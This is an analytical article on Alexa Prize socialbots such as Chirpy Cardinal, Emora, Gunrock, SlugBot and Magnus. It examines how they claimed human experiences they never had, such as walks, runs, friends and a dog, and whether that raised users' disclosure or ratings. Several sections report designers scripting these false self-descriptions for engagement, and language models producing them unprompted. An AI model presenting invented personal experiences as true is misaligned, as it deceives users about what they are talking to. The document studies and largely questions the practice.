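| Human | "I've just been chilling all day and catching up with my friends." | Magnus | No |
| Ambiguous | "I read [book] last year" | Chirpy Cardinal | Only if processing a text counts as reading it |
| Machine-perspective | "I really like sports, but am unable to physically play" | Gunrock | The part about not playing is true |
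| About other users | "I've noticed that a lot of people are feeling pretty positive today!" | Chirpy Cardinal | Yes, if the bot had checked |

### Four kinds of claim

*An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ravichander and Black, 2018) includes a dialogue with Magnus, Carnegie Mellon's bot in the first round. Ravichander and Black wrote the dialogue to resemble the real conversations, which they kept confidential. In it, Magnus says its friends "just got married" and later mentions a weekend spent watching television.

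Chirpy Cardinal also claimed human experiences. It told some users that it had been for a walk and enjoyed the fresh air, and others that it had been "missing my friends a lot". Some of its opinions implied such experiences too. When it said "Mexico is one of my favorite places. I love the food and beaches!", it implied that it had eaten Mexican food and been to a beach.

Claims about films and books are more ambiguous. Software that had processed the full text of a novel might be said to have read it, but Chirpy had not done this. Paranjape and colleagues describe a module that responded when a user brought up a new subject. If Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, listed the subject as a book, the module could insert the title into a ready-made line saying that Chirpy had read it last year and "couldn't put it down". The researchers mention no other condition, so Chirpy could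 apparently have claimed to have read a book before it was published.

Machine-perspective claims, such as Gunrock's regret about sport, are consistent with the bot being a machine. In a sample dialogue, Chirpy says it learns from films what the world is like "outside of the cloud", a joke about the remote servers it ran on. The following year's version of Chirpy had a module called Aliens, in which the bot could talk about extraterrestrial life and its own identity and sense of purpose. Chi and colleagues made the module available only after 30 turns of conversation, when they thought the bot and the user would have built up enough rapport.

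These lines are more plausible because they take a machine's perspective, but they are still partly invented. Gunrock really couldn't play sports, but its designers made up its liking for them.

Socialbots could truthfully have reported one kind of experience, talking to a great many people. Chirpy held about 1,000 conversations a day in 2021. Its team wrote one line saying that people were feeling positive and another saying that many were "feeling kind of down recently". Either could have been a real observation, but Paranjape and colleagues describe no step in which the bot consulted its conversations before using them.

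The boundaries between these kinds are rough, and the crowd workers didn't distinguish them sharply either. Gros and colleagues asked some workers to imagine a humanoid robot and others a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker. The workers rated the humanoid robot's lines only slightly more possible than the chatbot's (3.62 out of 5 against 3.48), even though a humanoid robot could at least go for a walk. The researchers also read 215 explanations from people who had given a middling or low rating. In 25, the person said that machines can't have feelings or preferences, but 80 were too unclear to classify.

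### How teams scripted an experience

Magnus followed a fixed sequence of topics: a greeting, television, films, a word game and open conversation. Its designers wrote a personal anecdote into the greeting of one version and left it out of another to compare how users responded.

In the open conversation, Magnus stopped using the script and instead searched about four million questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, a website where users answered one another's questions. It replied with the most relevant text it could find, so the team had much less control over what the bot said about its past. If the best match came from somebody describing a divorce, for example, Magnus could claim to have a former spouse.

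Chirpy's team assembled the bot's experiences from parts. They wrote ten versions of a question asking users how they were feeling, nine of which began with a remark about feelings. The remark could be positive, negative, or negative with a hopeful ending, and could concern either other people or the bot. Remarks about the bot could include an anecdote. The walk appears in two of these anecdotes. It felt good in the positive version, and helped Chirpy "get some perspective" after a bad spell in the hopeful one. The team was testing which version drew the longest answers, so the bot's mood and its reason for walking depended on the version a user received.

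### The dreams of an Echo device

SlugBot's designers gave it elaborate stories that didn't require a human past. Bowden and colleagues report that, to make the bot's personality more distinctive, the designers collected 50 vivid dreams told from the perspective of an Echo device. They labelled each dream by topic, so when the bot ran out of things to say about science fiction, for instance, it could offer a science-fiction dream.

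A dream is a clever choice for this purpose because the bot can describe any event in it without claiming that the event happened, though it still has to pretend that it dreams.

In one example, a user agrees to talk about science fiction, and SlugBot remarks that it is "literally a creation of somebody else's science fiction". When the user asks for a story, SlugBot reminds them that they can interrupt at any time by saying its wake word, and asks, "Sound good?" It asks the user to assume that there is air in space, "Okay?", then describes living stars clinging to the sails and masts of a ship and adds, "Beautiful, right?" When a starmaid appears, SlugBot checks that the user knows what a mermaid is, then explains that a starmaid is a kind of space mermaid. The story ends with SlugBot waking up "right at the best part!"

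Somebody telling a story in person can see whether the listener is interested, but a smart speaker can't, and a long speech from one leaves the user with little to do. SlugBot therefore told its stories in instalments and ended each with a tag question such as "right?" to give the user a turn. If the user said "yeah", the bot continued. A user who had lost interest could say so or change the subject.

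Bowden and colleagues had a reason to offer this choice, because people in their laboratory study complained that SlugBot controlled ordinary conversations too much. Storytelling was also the bot's highest-rated activity. It included the dreams as well as existing fables and personal narratives that the team had gathered.

Outside the dreams, SlugBot doesn't always speak from a machine's perspective. In a conversation about music, it says it "spent hours listening to music every week". Even the starmaid dream has a human detail, as the bot asks the user to imagine air in space so that "we can breathe".

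### Emora's life as a student

Emora, which won in 2020, claimed the most complete human life of these bots. In *Emora*, Finch, Finch and colleagues (2020) write that they wanted it to feel "more like a caring friend to users than an information desk". They cite research indicating that people mostly talk to each other about personal information, opinions and experiences, whereas earlier socialbots tended to pick out a name the user mentioned and respond with trivia.

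The designers also thought that opinions alone were too impersonal. They distinguished an opinion about a film from an opinion about a class the speaker is taking, because the class is part of the speaker's daily life. Emora needed a daily life of its own to hold conversations of the second kind.

Emora's team made it a student who loved the outdoors, had a dog and often saw friends. When a user talked about any pet, Emora responded with stories about its dog. It also described its style of playing basketball and its trips to live games, whereas Gunrock had said that it could not play basketball itself. In a sample conversation from early in the pandemic, Emora sympathises with a user struggling to buy groceries: "None of my friends can find necessities like toilet paper in stores anywhere."

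Emora also had a fascination with teleportation. Finch and colleagues chose a topic few users would think to bring up because they wanted the bot to raise it unprompted and seem to have "her own agency and interests".

Emora asked users about school, work, siblings, relationships, home and children, and people often ask such questions back. Its life story gave it answers, so it didn't have to dodge. The story also included school, friends and a dog, which are part of many users' lives, and this made it easier for Emora to claim common ground.

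To bring up its experiences at suitable moments, Emora used a state machine, a map of the points a conversation can reach and the remarks that lead from one to the next. It also kept a table of what it had learned about the user. The sample conversation shows how the two worked together:

1. Emora asks whether the pandemic has changed the user's life, and the user says their school has moved online. Emora records that the user is a student and is studying remotely.
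2. Emora saves its place in the pandemic conversation and asks about the online classes.
3. When that subject runs out, Emora returns to the pandemic.
4. Several turns later, Emora brings up the stored fact and adds its own: "I am actually a student too." It then asks whether the user likes school.

Emora's claim to be a student was part of a fixed profile, though it seems like a response to the user. The bot could bring it up whenever it was relevant to the person it was talking to. The designers wrote nearly all of Emora's lines by hand because they considered language models too difficult to control and wanted a consistent personality. The same team made up the dog, the friends and the degree, so they could check these details against each other.

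### Why language models claimed experiences unasked

Chirpy's language models also generated claims about friends and exercise, though nobody had written these into a profile. A language model learns to predict which words are likely to come next in its training text. If it is trained on conversations between people, it is likely to answer a question about its day by describing a person's day, even when it is speaking for a chatbot, unless its designers prevent this.

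In the 2019–20 round, Chirpy's Neural Chat module used OpenAI's GPT-2. The team trained the model further on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. They trained it to play the listener, which should have limited how much it talked about itself.

For each reply, the module produced 20 candidates. It picked each word partly at random, but only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. A second setting, the temperature, determined how strongly it favoured the likeliest of these. If the model gives word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of that word at temperature *T* is

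$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Chirpy used a temperature of 0.7. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about seven times as likely at 0.7. This makes conventional replies more likely, such as saying that you like seeing your friends.

The module then usually chose a candidate that contained a question, to keep the conversation moving. If six or fewer of the 20 candidates had one, the module ended the discussion with a statement, because the developers took this as a sign that the model was uncertain about what to ask. In the sample dialogue, the user plans to hang out with friends. Chirpy replies, "I love spending time with friends", and asks what they will do together. The selection rule favoured this reply because it contained a question, regardless of Chirpy's claim to love spending time with friends.

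When the user says they may watch a film, the scripted film module takes over and produces the line about life "outside of the cloud". Chirpy thus claims to have a social life and, within two turns, implies that it lives on a server.

GPT-2 also filled in when no other module had an answer. Later in the same dialogue, one of these fallback replies gives Chirpy a musical background: "I like the violin, but I'm more of a classical music player." The team filtered the fallback replies, but the examples they give of removed text are questions and advice. Paranjape and colleagues also found that the model confused its own earlier remarks with the user's, which may also have led it to claim the user's experiences as its own.

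For the 2020–21 round, the team replaced GPT-2 with a smaller, faster version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. In one exchange that Chi and colleagues print, the new model claims to have been running even though the user has just called it Alexa. The bot has asked what the user did today, and the user replies, "Alexa, what's up?" The model answers, "Nothing much. I just got back from a run. I'm exhausted."

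A version of GPT-2 given the same exchange said it was sorry to hear that and asked what had happened. This reply makes little sense, but it makes no claim about exercise. The researchers judged BlenderBot's replies better overall, and its answer about the run is more natural because it is what a person might say.

Gros and colleagues measured how common lines impossible for a machine are in the conversations developers use for training. They took about 100 examples from each source and counted a line as impossible if its average or median rating fell below 3 out of 5.

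| Source | What it contains | Lines judged impossible |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat personas | Descriptions of characters for crowd workers to play | About 50% |
| BlenderBot | The chatbot's own replies to a person | About 33% |
| Multi-Session Chat | Crowd workers getting to know each other in character | About 30% |
| Reddit | Discussions on popular forums | About 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversations based on Wikipedia articles | About 14% |
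| EmpatheticDialogues | Replies from the listener | About 10% |
| MultiWOZ | Restaurant reservations and similar tasks | Almost none |

These figures suggest that Chirpy's change of model made pretended experiences more common. GPT-2 was trained on listeners' replies, whereas BlenderBot was trained on a mixture of data that included people playing human characters. If a third of BlenderBot's replies claim something impossible for a machine, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such claim in five replies is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. At the listeners' rate of 10%, it would be 41%. The comparison is only a rough guide, because replies in a real conversation aren't independent and a model needn't match the rate in its training data.

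### Attempts to control what the models claimed

Chi and colleagues limited conversations run by the model alone to five replies, because the quality soon deteriorated. The run passed all of their software's filters, which removed candidate replies that were offensive, empty or repetitive, and most of those that asked questions.

Chirpy's team did suppress one false claim. After about seven turns, the model tended to say things like "I have to go", which it had learned from the short crowd-worker conversations in its training data. The designers blocked these phrases because they spoiled the conversation, apparently not because they were false.

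Chirpy's designers had more control when they gave the model an unfinished sentence to complete, as they did for its remarks about actors. If a user was upset, the opening might be "That sounds frustrating. I hope that", which kept the attention on the user's problem. In their example, the model adds "she feels better soon". But the designers could also write an opening that effectively asked the model to claim an experience it hadn't had, such as eating sandwiches. For a user who liked hoagies, a type of sandwich, the bot began "I especially love", and the model completed this with "mine with a little cheese and bacon!"

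Other teams in that round controlled different aspects of their models. According to Hu and colleagues, Alquist's designers experimented with telling their model whether to produce a question or a statement, and Athena's model followed a plan for what kind of remark to make next. Amazon was working on models that could express condolences, keep to the user's topic and stay faithful to a supplied set of facts. None of these controls concerned the bot's account of its own life. Designers can check a reply about a film's date against supplied facts, but they have no document for checking a bot's claim that it went running.

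Amazon may have helped to spread invented experiences. It gave every team a language model trained on conversations with the five best socialbots from January to May 2020, selected by user rating. Emora won that year, so its claims about a dog and friends were very probably in the training data. A line that one team had written for a fictional student could then turn up in another team's bot without the rest of the student's backstory.

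Amazon's five-level scale for grading replies also favoured sounding human. Annotators could give the second-highest grade to a logical, accurate reply that was "obviously coming from a bot", but the top grade required that it be hard to tell whether a bot had produced the reply. An answer such as "I'm software, so I don't go running" was therefore unlikely to get the top grade.

Contradictions were difficult to prevent because the models had short memories. Chirpy's 2021 model could use only the last 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of the conversation, probably about a hundred words. Once its mention of a run fell outside that limit, the model could no longer take it into account. Chi and colleagues tried to keep the whole conversation coherent by surrounding the generated replies with scripted material, and the five-turn limit gave the model fewer chances to contradict itself. But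 a generated claim could still conflict with what the scripted modules said about the bot. By 2023, language models had taken over the main role in the bots, so presumably less of the conversation came from scripts that could keep a persona consistent.

Gros and colleagues tested a more direct solution by training software to recognise lines that a machine couldn't truthfully say. One of their better classifiers caught 84% of these, but only 41% of the lines it flagged were impossible. If 19 of a bot's 100 replies were impossible, roughly the proportion in the researchers' data, the classifier would catch 16 of them and also reject about 23 harmless replies. The researchers thought this too poor for a finished product. It might be less of a problem for a module like Chirpy's, which generated 20 candidates and needed only one.

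They also gave GPT-3 an introduction stating that the conversation was with an AI assistant, followed by remarks that tended to draw human-sounding answers. People still judged about 17% of the largest model's replies impossible for a machine, and models with around a billion parameters did no better or worse than one with 175 billion. The test used only 40 remarks and the models available in 2022, so it provides little evidence about newer ones.

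The researchers also suggested changing the training data. Developers who pay people to write a chatbot's side of a conversation could tell those writers that they are playing a machine. SlugBot's designers had already done something similar in 2018, when they collected dreams that an Echo might have.

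## Did users open up when the bot talked about itself?

Teams that gave their bots anecdotes hoped users would answer with something about themselves. Psychologists call this tendency reciprocity. When one person volunteers a feeling, opinion or experience, known as a self-disclosure, the other becomes more likely to do the same. Ravichander and Black list several explanations from earlier research. The listener may feel obliged to give something back, may be following a convention of conversation, or may take the disclosure as a sign of trust and liking. Liking may not be essential, since Valerian Derlega and colleagues found in 1973 that people returned disclosures regardless of how much they liked the person who made them.

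Some of these explanations fit a machine better than others. Users who know that Magnus is software can hardly think that it trusts them, or that they owe it something for telling them its friends got married. Convention is a more plausible explanation, because people follow conventions without checking that the other party is sincere. Someone who automatically says "fine, and you?" to a cashier might say it to a smart speaker.

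There was already some evidence of reciprocity toward computers. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) recounts Youngme Moon's finding in 2000 that people disclosed more to a computer that had disclosed something first. But Moon's participants answered a series of interview questions in text, while Alexa Prize users talked aloud at home for their own amusement and could leave whenever they liked.

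### The anecdote in the greeting

Ravichander and Black tested reciprocity on 1,507 people who talked to Magnus over three days, randomly assigning each to one of two versions of the bot. Both versions asked about the user's day. One then described its own day, added a personal anecdote, and asked whether the user had anything special to report. The other asked the same question without the anecdote and disclosed things only later, on superficial topics such as films and television. In the open conversation at the end, either version could disclose anything.

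The researchers counted a reply as disclosure only if the user volunteered something. When the bot asked whether the user had seen the film Arrival, a plain "yes" didn't count, but adding that it was a favourite did. When it asked whether anything special was happening, "not really" didn't count, but mentioning a trip to the lake with the dogs did. This strict rule was sensible because Magnus asked a lot of questions, and under a looser one every simple answer would have counted as disclosure.

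Users disclosed something in their next turn 56.5% of the time after hearing the anecdote, compared with 35.5% after hearing only the question. The table includes this result and the paper's other comparisons.

| What the researchers compared | Randomised? | Who labelled the replies | After the bot disclosed | After it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply after the anecdote or the plain question | Yes | Classifier | 56.5% | 35.5% |
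| First reply after the anecdote or the plain question | Yes | Human annotator | 62.6% | 44.4% |
| Replies throughout the conversation | No | Classifier | 21.6% | 7.4% |
| Replies throughout the conversation | No | Human annotator | 24.3% | 10.5% |

The annotator labelled the 319 conversations that users had rated. Three more people labelled a sample, and the four agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers then trained a classifier on the annotator's labels and applied it to 811 conversations that lasted more than three turns. In a test, it missed 31% of the disclosures, and 23% of the replies it labelled as disclosure were not disclosures.

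The classifier could also have exaggerated the effect that the researchers were measuring, because one of its inputs was whether the bot had just disclosed something. If it learned from the annotator's labels that disclosure tends to follow disclosure, it would be more likely to label a reply to an anecdote as disclosure. The annotator's labels are therefore the better evidence. They still show a gap of 18 percentage points, so the classifier didn't create the effect. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error puts that gap between about 7 and 29 points.

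The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the anecdote version very probably did cause people to disclose more. But the 319 conversations exclude everyone who left without giving a rating, and the 811 exclude everyone who left almost at once. If the anecdote drove away reserved users, average disclosure among those who remained would be higher even if the anecdote made no one more open.

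It is harder to say why the anecdote worked. Users may have reciprocated, sharing something about themselves because the bot had done so, or the anecdote may have shown them what sort of answer would fit. "Anything special?" is a vague question, and many people will say no to it. After hearing that somebody spent the day catching up with friends, a user knows that going to see a play is worth mentioning. If this second explanation is right, a story about another person would have worked as well as one about the bot. Magnus either told an anecdote about itself or told none, so the experiment can't tell us which explanation is right.

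### Did the effect last?

Over whole conversations, users disclosed something after 21.6% of the turns in which the bot had disclosed, and after 7.4% of the others. This threefold difference is a correlation and much weaker evidence than the first result, because nobody randomly chose the turns in which Magnus would talk about itself. Magnus disclosed things in the greeting and in conversation about films, television and whatever the user brought up, where people also naturally mention their own lives. It also offered a word game, which Ravichander and Black say gave users no opportunity to disclose anything. They left conversations with the game out of some of their other analyses but don't mention doing so for this one.

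Differences between users could also produce the correlation. People who disclosed something at the start did so again in 24.6% of their later turns, against 9% for people who didn't. They also stayed longer, averaging 37 turns against 32, and were more willing to try the word game. A talkative person who stayed to the end would reach the open conversation, where Magnus might repeat personal remarks from Yahoo Answers. That user would add many pairs of disclosures to the total without having reciprocated anything.

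Comparing how the two randomly assigned groups talked is a fairer test of a lasting effect. Users who got the early anecdote used more first-person pronouns (an average of 0.84 against 0.57) and more nouns, and repeated more of the bot's words. Their replies averaged 4.4 words against 4.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the anecdote may have had some influence beyond the next reply, but users still gave short replies. The researchers found no reliable link between disclosure and ratings, so there was no clear effect on liking either.

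### Whose feelings got the longest replies?

Chirpy Cardinal's designers came closer to testing whether the bot needed to talk about itself. They used ten versions of a question about how users were feeling. The versions varied in mood and in whether the feeling was the bot's own or other people's. The plainest version mentioned no feelings and said only that the bot wanted to check in.

Paranjape and colleagues measured the average length of users' replies and found that the plain version got the shortest ones. Negative remarks got longer replies than positive ones, perhaps because users then found it easier to answer honestly instead of saying "I'm fine". When the bot said it felt down itself, adding an anecdote made the replies longer still. The researchers suggest that the anecdote made the bot more specific or easier to relate to. Using the user's name made no difference.

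Users said more about positive feelings when the bot claimed the feeling for itself, but more about negative feelings when it attributed them to other people. One possible reason is that "a lot of people are feeling kind of down" tells users they are not alone, whereas a smart speaker's claim to feel down requires them to sympathize with it, or to pretend it has feelings, when they are supposed to be talking about themselves. The team ran the bot during the coronavirus pandemic, when the remark about other people was also easy to believe.

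A remark about other people's feelings could have been true, but the bot's story about a walk could not. Any remark about feelings got longer replies than none, so the team could have had longer replies without claiming that the bot felt anything. Negative feelings got the longest replies, and for these a remark about other people got longer replies than the bot's bare claim to feel down. Pretence may still have helped in some cases. The bot's claim to be in a good mood got longer replies than the corresponding remark about other people, and adding an anecdote lengthened replies when the bot claimed to be in a bad mood. Paranjape and colleagues' written account doesn't compare an anecdote about the bot's bad mood with a remark about other people's, the comparison that would matter most to a team deciding whether to invent an anecdote.

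There are also reasons for some caution about the results. The researchers say only that they "tried" the different introductions, so we can only assume that users were assigned to them at random. The plain version was the shortest, and people may give longer replies to longer remarks regardless of content. A reply can also be long without being open. For example, "I'm okay I guess but why are you asking me that" discloses very little.

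### An opinion before the question

Chirpy's team also tested a less intimate kind of openness: whether users would bring up something new to talk about. The bot had been asking people to name things, such as a place they would love to visit, and many couldn't think of any. The team tried having the bot make a remark of its own, such as claiming to love Mexico's food and beaches, either with the question or instead of it. They measured how often users mentioned something new, which in practice meant anything with a Wikipedia article.

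| What the bot said | Share of turns in which the user named something new |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.264 ± 0.027 |
| Statement only | 0.272 ± 0.012 |
| Statement, then question | 0.328 ± 0.016 |

Combining the statement with the question beat the question alone by about six percentage points. If the reported intervals are 95% intervals, like those for the team's test of disagreement, the true gap is probably between three and ten points. Paranjape and colleagues think the statement gave users an example and briefly took the attention off them. Neither benefit depends on the bot having been to a beach. "Lots of people tell me they'd love to see Mexico" would also do both, and Chirpy could have said it truthfully if enough people had told it that.

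Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, members of the same team, later compared three kinds of statement in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (2021). Their bot chose at random between a personal opinion, a personal experience and a general statement. A Stanford blog post on the research illustrates these with a television series: "I like Bojack Horseman", "I watched Bojack Horseman yesterday", and a sentence naming its creators.

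When the bot made a statement without asking a question, users replied with an average of 4.61 words to opinions, 4.25 to experiences and 4.15 to general statements. Only the difference between opinions and general statements was statistically significant. Replies to opinions also contained more noun phrases than replies to the other two, which suggests that the extra words had some content. When the bot followed its statement with a question, the kind of statement made no significant difference.

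This is the most direct evidence on whether a bot had to pretend to have done things, and it suggests that it didn't. Claiming an experience produced no gain that the team could distinguish from chance, while stating a simple opinion produced a small gain of half a word. An opinion can be a pretence too, but saying "I like Bojack Horseman" involves much less pretence than claiming to have watched it yesterday. The researchers' examples didn't perfectly separate the two, however, since their sample experience, about eating a lot of ice cream, begins with the opinion that snacks are the best part of quarantine. The test also covered only a single turn.

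The team then had three graduate students, who didn't know what the experiment was about, grade how much users steered the conversation. They read 50 replies to personal opinions given without a question and 50 replies to ordinary turns, in which the bot had typically asked one. They graded 21 of the replies to opinions "medium", a category that includes volunteering something the bot hadn't asked for, compared with 7 of the replies to ordinary turns. They graded almost none of the replies to opinions "low", but this means little, because the grading scheme allowed that grade only after a narrow question. Replies that gave no direction were also more common after opinions (15, compared with 10), as were abrupt changes of subject (7, compared with 3).

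### Facts, opinions and feelings

The most detailed experiment on how much a chatbot should disclose about itself took place outside the competition, but used a bot built partly from Gunrock 2.0's software. For *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), Liang, Shi and colleagues recruited 372 film lovers through Mechanical Turk to chat with the bot by text. Each person had one conversation about films and one about the pandemic, and the bot ended each by recommending a film or a way for them to look after themselves.

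The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the bot. The first disclosed only facts about itself, the second added opinions, and the third added feelings as well. The fourth began with facts and moved to opinions or feelings only after the user had done so. Even the "facts" included made-up human experiences, such as "I remember watching Titanic". The experiment therefore compares amounts and kinds of disclosure, but no version spoke honestly as a machine.

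To measure reciprocity, Liang and colleagues took all the turns from the first three versions and sorted them by what the bot had just disclosed. Users were more likely to offer opinions and feelings after the bot had done so. Their replies were longer too:

| What the bot had just disclosed | Words per reply, films | Words per reply, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself | 6.71 | 9.72 |
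| An opinion | 8.49 | 11.48 |
| A feeling | 8.93 | 12.36 |

Most of the increase came with opinions, and the difference between opinions and feelings was not statistically significant. This agrees with Hardy and colleagues' result, because the "facts" here were partly claimed experiences. Users usually stayed a level or two below the bot's level of disclosure, so a bot that expressed a feeling might get an opinion back.

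Sorting the turns this way weakens the benefit of random assignment, since some of the difference may come from what the bot was asking about at the time. The researchers acknowledge that the bot also spoke longer when it disclosed more. Like Ravichander and Black, they used a classifier that could see the bot's previous remark. The classifier treated an exclamation mark as a sign of emotion, so "I totally support online shopping!" was counted as emotional disclosure.

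The survey answers allow a cleaner comparison of the randomly assigned groups. People found the version with feelings warmer than the factual one on both topics. They also liked its recommendations more than those from the version with only facts and opinions, but were no more inclined to follow them. The version that waited for the user to open up first seemed less warm than the one that volunteered its feelings. Several of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons.

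In one exchange, a user reciprocated even though the bot's disclosure was obviously false. The bot said it had been stuck at its house for a week and asked how the user filled their time at home. "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" the user replied, and then described working on the computer, reading and repeatedly letting the dog in and out. The user seems to have been answering the question rather than feeling obliged to share something in return. That is roughly what one would expect if users were following a convention of conversation, although a single exchange can't establish it.

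### A robot that put people off

In a more recent experiment, disclosure by a machine had the opposite effect. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside an industrial robot arm that made small talk using a language model. For a randomly chosen half, the robot mentioned fictional experiences, including summaries of conversations it had supposedly had with other people. The other half heard little about the robot, but they disclosed more about themselves and rated it higher for teamwork.

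Pineda and colleagues contrast this with Ravichander and Black's finding, but the two conflict less than they seem to. The robots differed mainly in what people told them unprompted. In the statistical model, the talkative robot reduced disclosure by 0.46 on the model's scale, but a separate term added back 0.45 on turns when it had prompted the person. Magnus followed its anecdote with a question, so its users were also prompted, and in that situation the robot's stories apparently did little to reduce disclosure. People may also find personal stories stranger from an arm built for factory work than from a speaker they already talk to.

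Privacy is another likely reason. One participant disliked hearing what other people had told the robot, assumed it would repeat their own remarks to the next worker, and "didn't say anything afterwards". This reaction complicates the case for replacing invented experiences with true reports about other users. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes research in which people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they thought a machine would handle the information more securely. A chatbot that repeats other people's stories loses that advantage. Chirpy's remark that many people were feeling down was probably safer because it identified nobody.

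People also differ in what makes them willing to confide in a chatbot. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some participants were more willing to disclose when they thought the chatbot was capable of real feelings. Others preferred one that was clearly not human, because they felt less at risk of being judged by a chatbot whose emotions were obviously simulated. An anecdote about a weekend with friends might encourage the first group to open up but have no effect on the second, and an average over both would hide the difference.

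## Did backstories, opinions and stories raise user ratings?

Teams reached the finals on their user ratings, and an anecdote can make people say more without making them like the bot any better. Several teams reported higher ratings from users who had asked about the bot, heard its stories or exchanged opinions with it. Most of these findings come from comparing users who happened to have different conversations with the same bot, and a cheerful, patient user is likely both to ask a bot more about itself and to rate it higher. Random assignment avoids this problem. The Emora and Athena teams published ratings from randomised comparisons that bear on the question, though neither tested a bot with a backstory against the same bot without one.

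### Questions about Gunrock

Yu and colleagues analysed 34,432 user conversations with Gunrock from 5 January to 5 March 2019, when the team was making no changes to the bot. They left out conversations with fewer than three user turns, many of which had started by accident. The average rating was 3.65. They also counted how often each user asked about Gunrock itself, with questions such as "What's your favorite color?"

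Users who asked more of these questions gave higher ratings. The relationship was curved, so the researchers took the logarithm of both quantities before fitting a straight line. If *R* is the rating and *Q* is the number of questions, they found that

$$\log R = a + 0.10\,\log Q$$

where *a* is a constant. The predicted rating is therefore proportional to *Q* raised to the power 0.10, and doubling the number of questions multiplies it by 2^0.10, or about 1.07. In other words, twice as many questions went with a rating about 7% higher. Suppose that users who asked one question gave an average of 3.5 stars. The formula then predicts 3.75 stars for two questions, 4.02 for four and 4.31 for eight. At 64 questions it predicts 5.3 stars, which is impossible, so it can only hold over a limited range.

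The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure an effect of the backstory, because every user in the data talked to a Gunrock that had one. The analysis also leaves out users who asked no personal questions, presumably because zero has no logarithm. It therefore only compares people who asked Gunrock a little about itself with people who asked a lot.

People who were enjoying a long conversation had more chances to ask personal questions. Suppose everyone asks one every ten turns, and the answers don't affect how much they like the bot. A bored user leaves after ten turns, having asked one question, and gives two stars, while a happy user stays for forty turns, asks four questions and gives five stars. Ratings rise with the number of questions even though the backstory has contributed nothing. Yu and colleagues don't mention adjusting for conversation length.

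Data from another bot show how misleading such counts can be. In *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, Fang (2019) studied 68,453 rated conversations with Sounding Board, the winner of the first round. He correlated ratings with the number of turns in which users did various things, and then with the share of such turns.

| What the user did | Correlation of rating with the number of such turns | Correlation of rating with their share of the conversation |
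|---|---|---|
| Said something negative about the content | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Showed no interest in the content | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Asked for information or an opinion | 0.01 | −0.09 |

By raw count, users who criticised the content more often rated the bot slightly higher. This is because long conversations contain more of nearly everything, including criticism, and tend to get higher ratings. When Fang used shares instead of counts, the correlation became negative. The last row doesn't support the idea that users who ask more questions are happier, but it covers questions of all kinds, so it doesn't show what Yu and colleagues would have found for Gunrock if they had used shares too.

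Users' personalities may also have affected ratings. Sounding Board could give its users a short personality quiz, and Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Sounding Board*, found that extraverted users gave higher ratings, with a correlation of about 0.2 after adjusting for the number of turns. So did agreeable users and those open to new experiences. The researchers warn that the quiz is an imperfect measure and that people may answer a chatbot carelessly. Still, sociable people plausibly ask a bot more about itself and would have rated it well anyway.

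Yu and colleagues say only that a consistent personality with enough answers "may improve user satisfaction", which is a fair reading of the results. If Gunrock's answers had annoyed people, those who heard many of them would probably have given lower ratings, but they didn't.

### What Gunrock's pet owners showed

The same paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that conversations interleaving facts with "personal opinions and stories" led to greater satisfaction. The evidence comes from the animal module, which asked users whether they had ever had a pet. If they had, Gunrock asked about the pet, by name if possible ("How long have you had Oliver?"), and also offered facts about animals. Otherwise, it offered only the facts.

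Users who said they had a pet rated the conversation 0.15 stars higher than those who said they didn't. The standard error was 0.06, so the true difference is probably between 0.03 and 0.27 stars.

Gunrock's questions were about the user's life, and the comparison involves no story about the bot. Even if the questions caused all of this difference, people may enjoy talking about their pets, even to a bot with no personality. The two groups also differed in whether they had a pet, and the researchers suggest that pet owners may be friendlier towards a socialbot.

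Yu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by asking only a randomly chosen half of the pet owners about their pets. To test the claim in their paper's abstract, they would have needed Gunrock to tell some users a story of its own and give others only the facts.

### SlugBot's stories

SlugBot's designers had more reason to credit storytelling with raising ratings. Bowden and colleagues collected over 10,000 conversations in August 2018 and sorted them by the activities they included. Users rated conversations that included a story much higher than the overall average of 3.09.

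| Activity | Average rating of conversations that included it | Average turns spent on it | Average time spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3.62 | 8.5 | 106 seconds |
| Games | 3.20 | 15.3 | 104 seconds |
| Chit-chat on a topic | 3.12 | 14.7 | 102 seconds |
| Search and factual answers | 3.01 | 5.3 | 45 seconds |

The difference of 0.42 stars between stories and games is large by the standards of these studies and unlikely to be due to chance. But users rated the whole conversation, so a conversation that included both chit-chat and a story counts towards both rows. Users could also choose what to do, and someone who asks a speaker for a story, or accepts its offer of one, is probably in the mood to be entertained.

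The order in which SlugBot used its material may also have raised the ratings for stories and games. SlugBot often turned to them after running out of other things to say about a topic. By then the most dissatisfied users would have left, and those who remained would have been inclined to give a good rating with or without a story. By contrast, SlugBot used search partly as a fallback when it had nothing better to say, so some of the low ratings for search may reflect the trouble that led to it.

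Even if storytelling did raise ratings, that would be weak evidence that personas do, because Bowden and colleagues don't rate the Echo dreams separately from the fables and personal narratives. Users learn nothing about the bot from a fable, so if the fables were the popular part, the bot's persona didn't raise the ratings.

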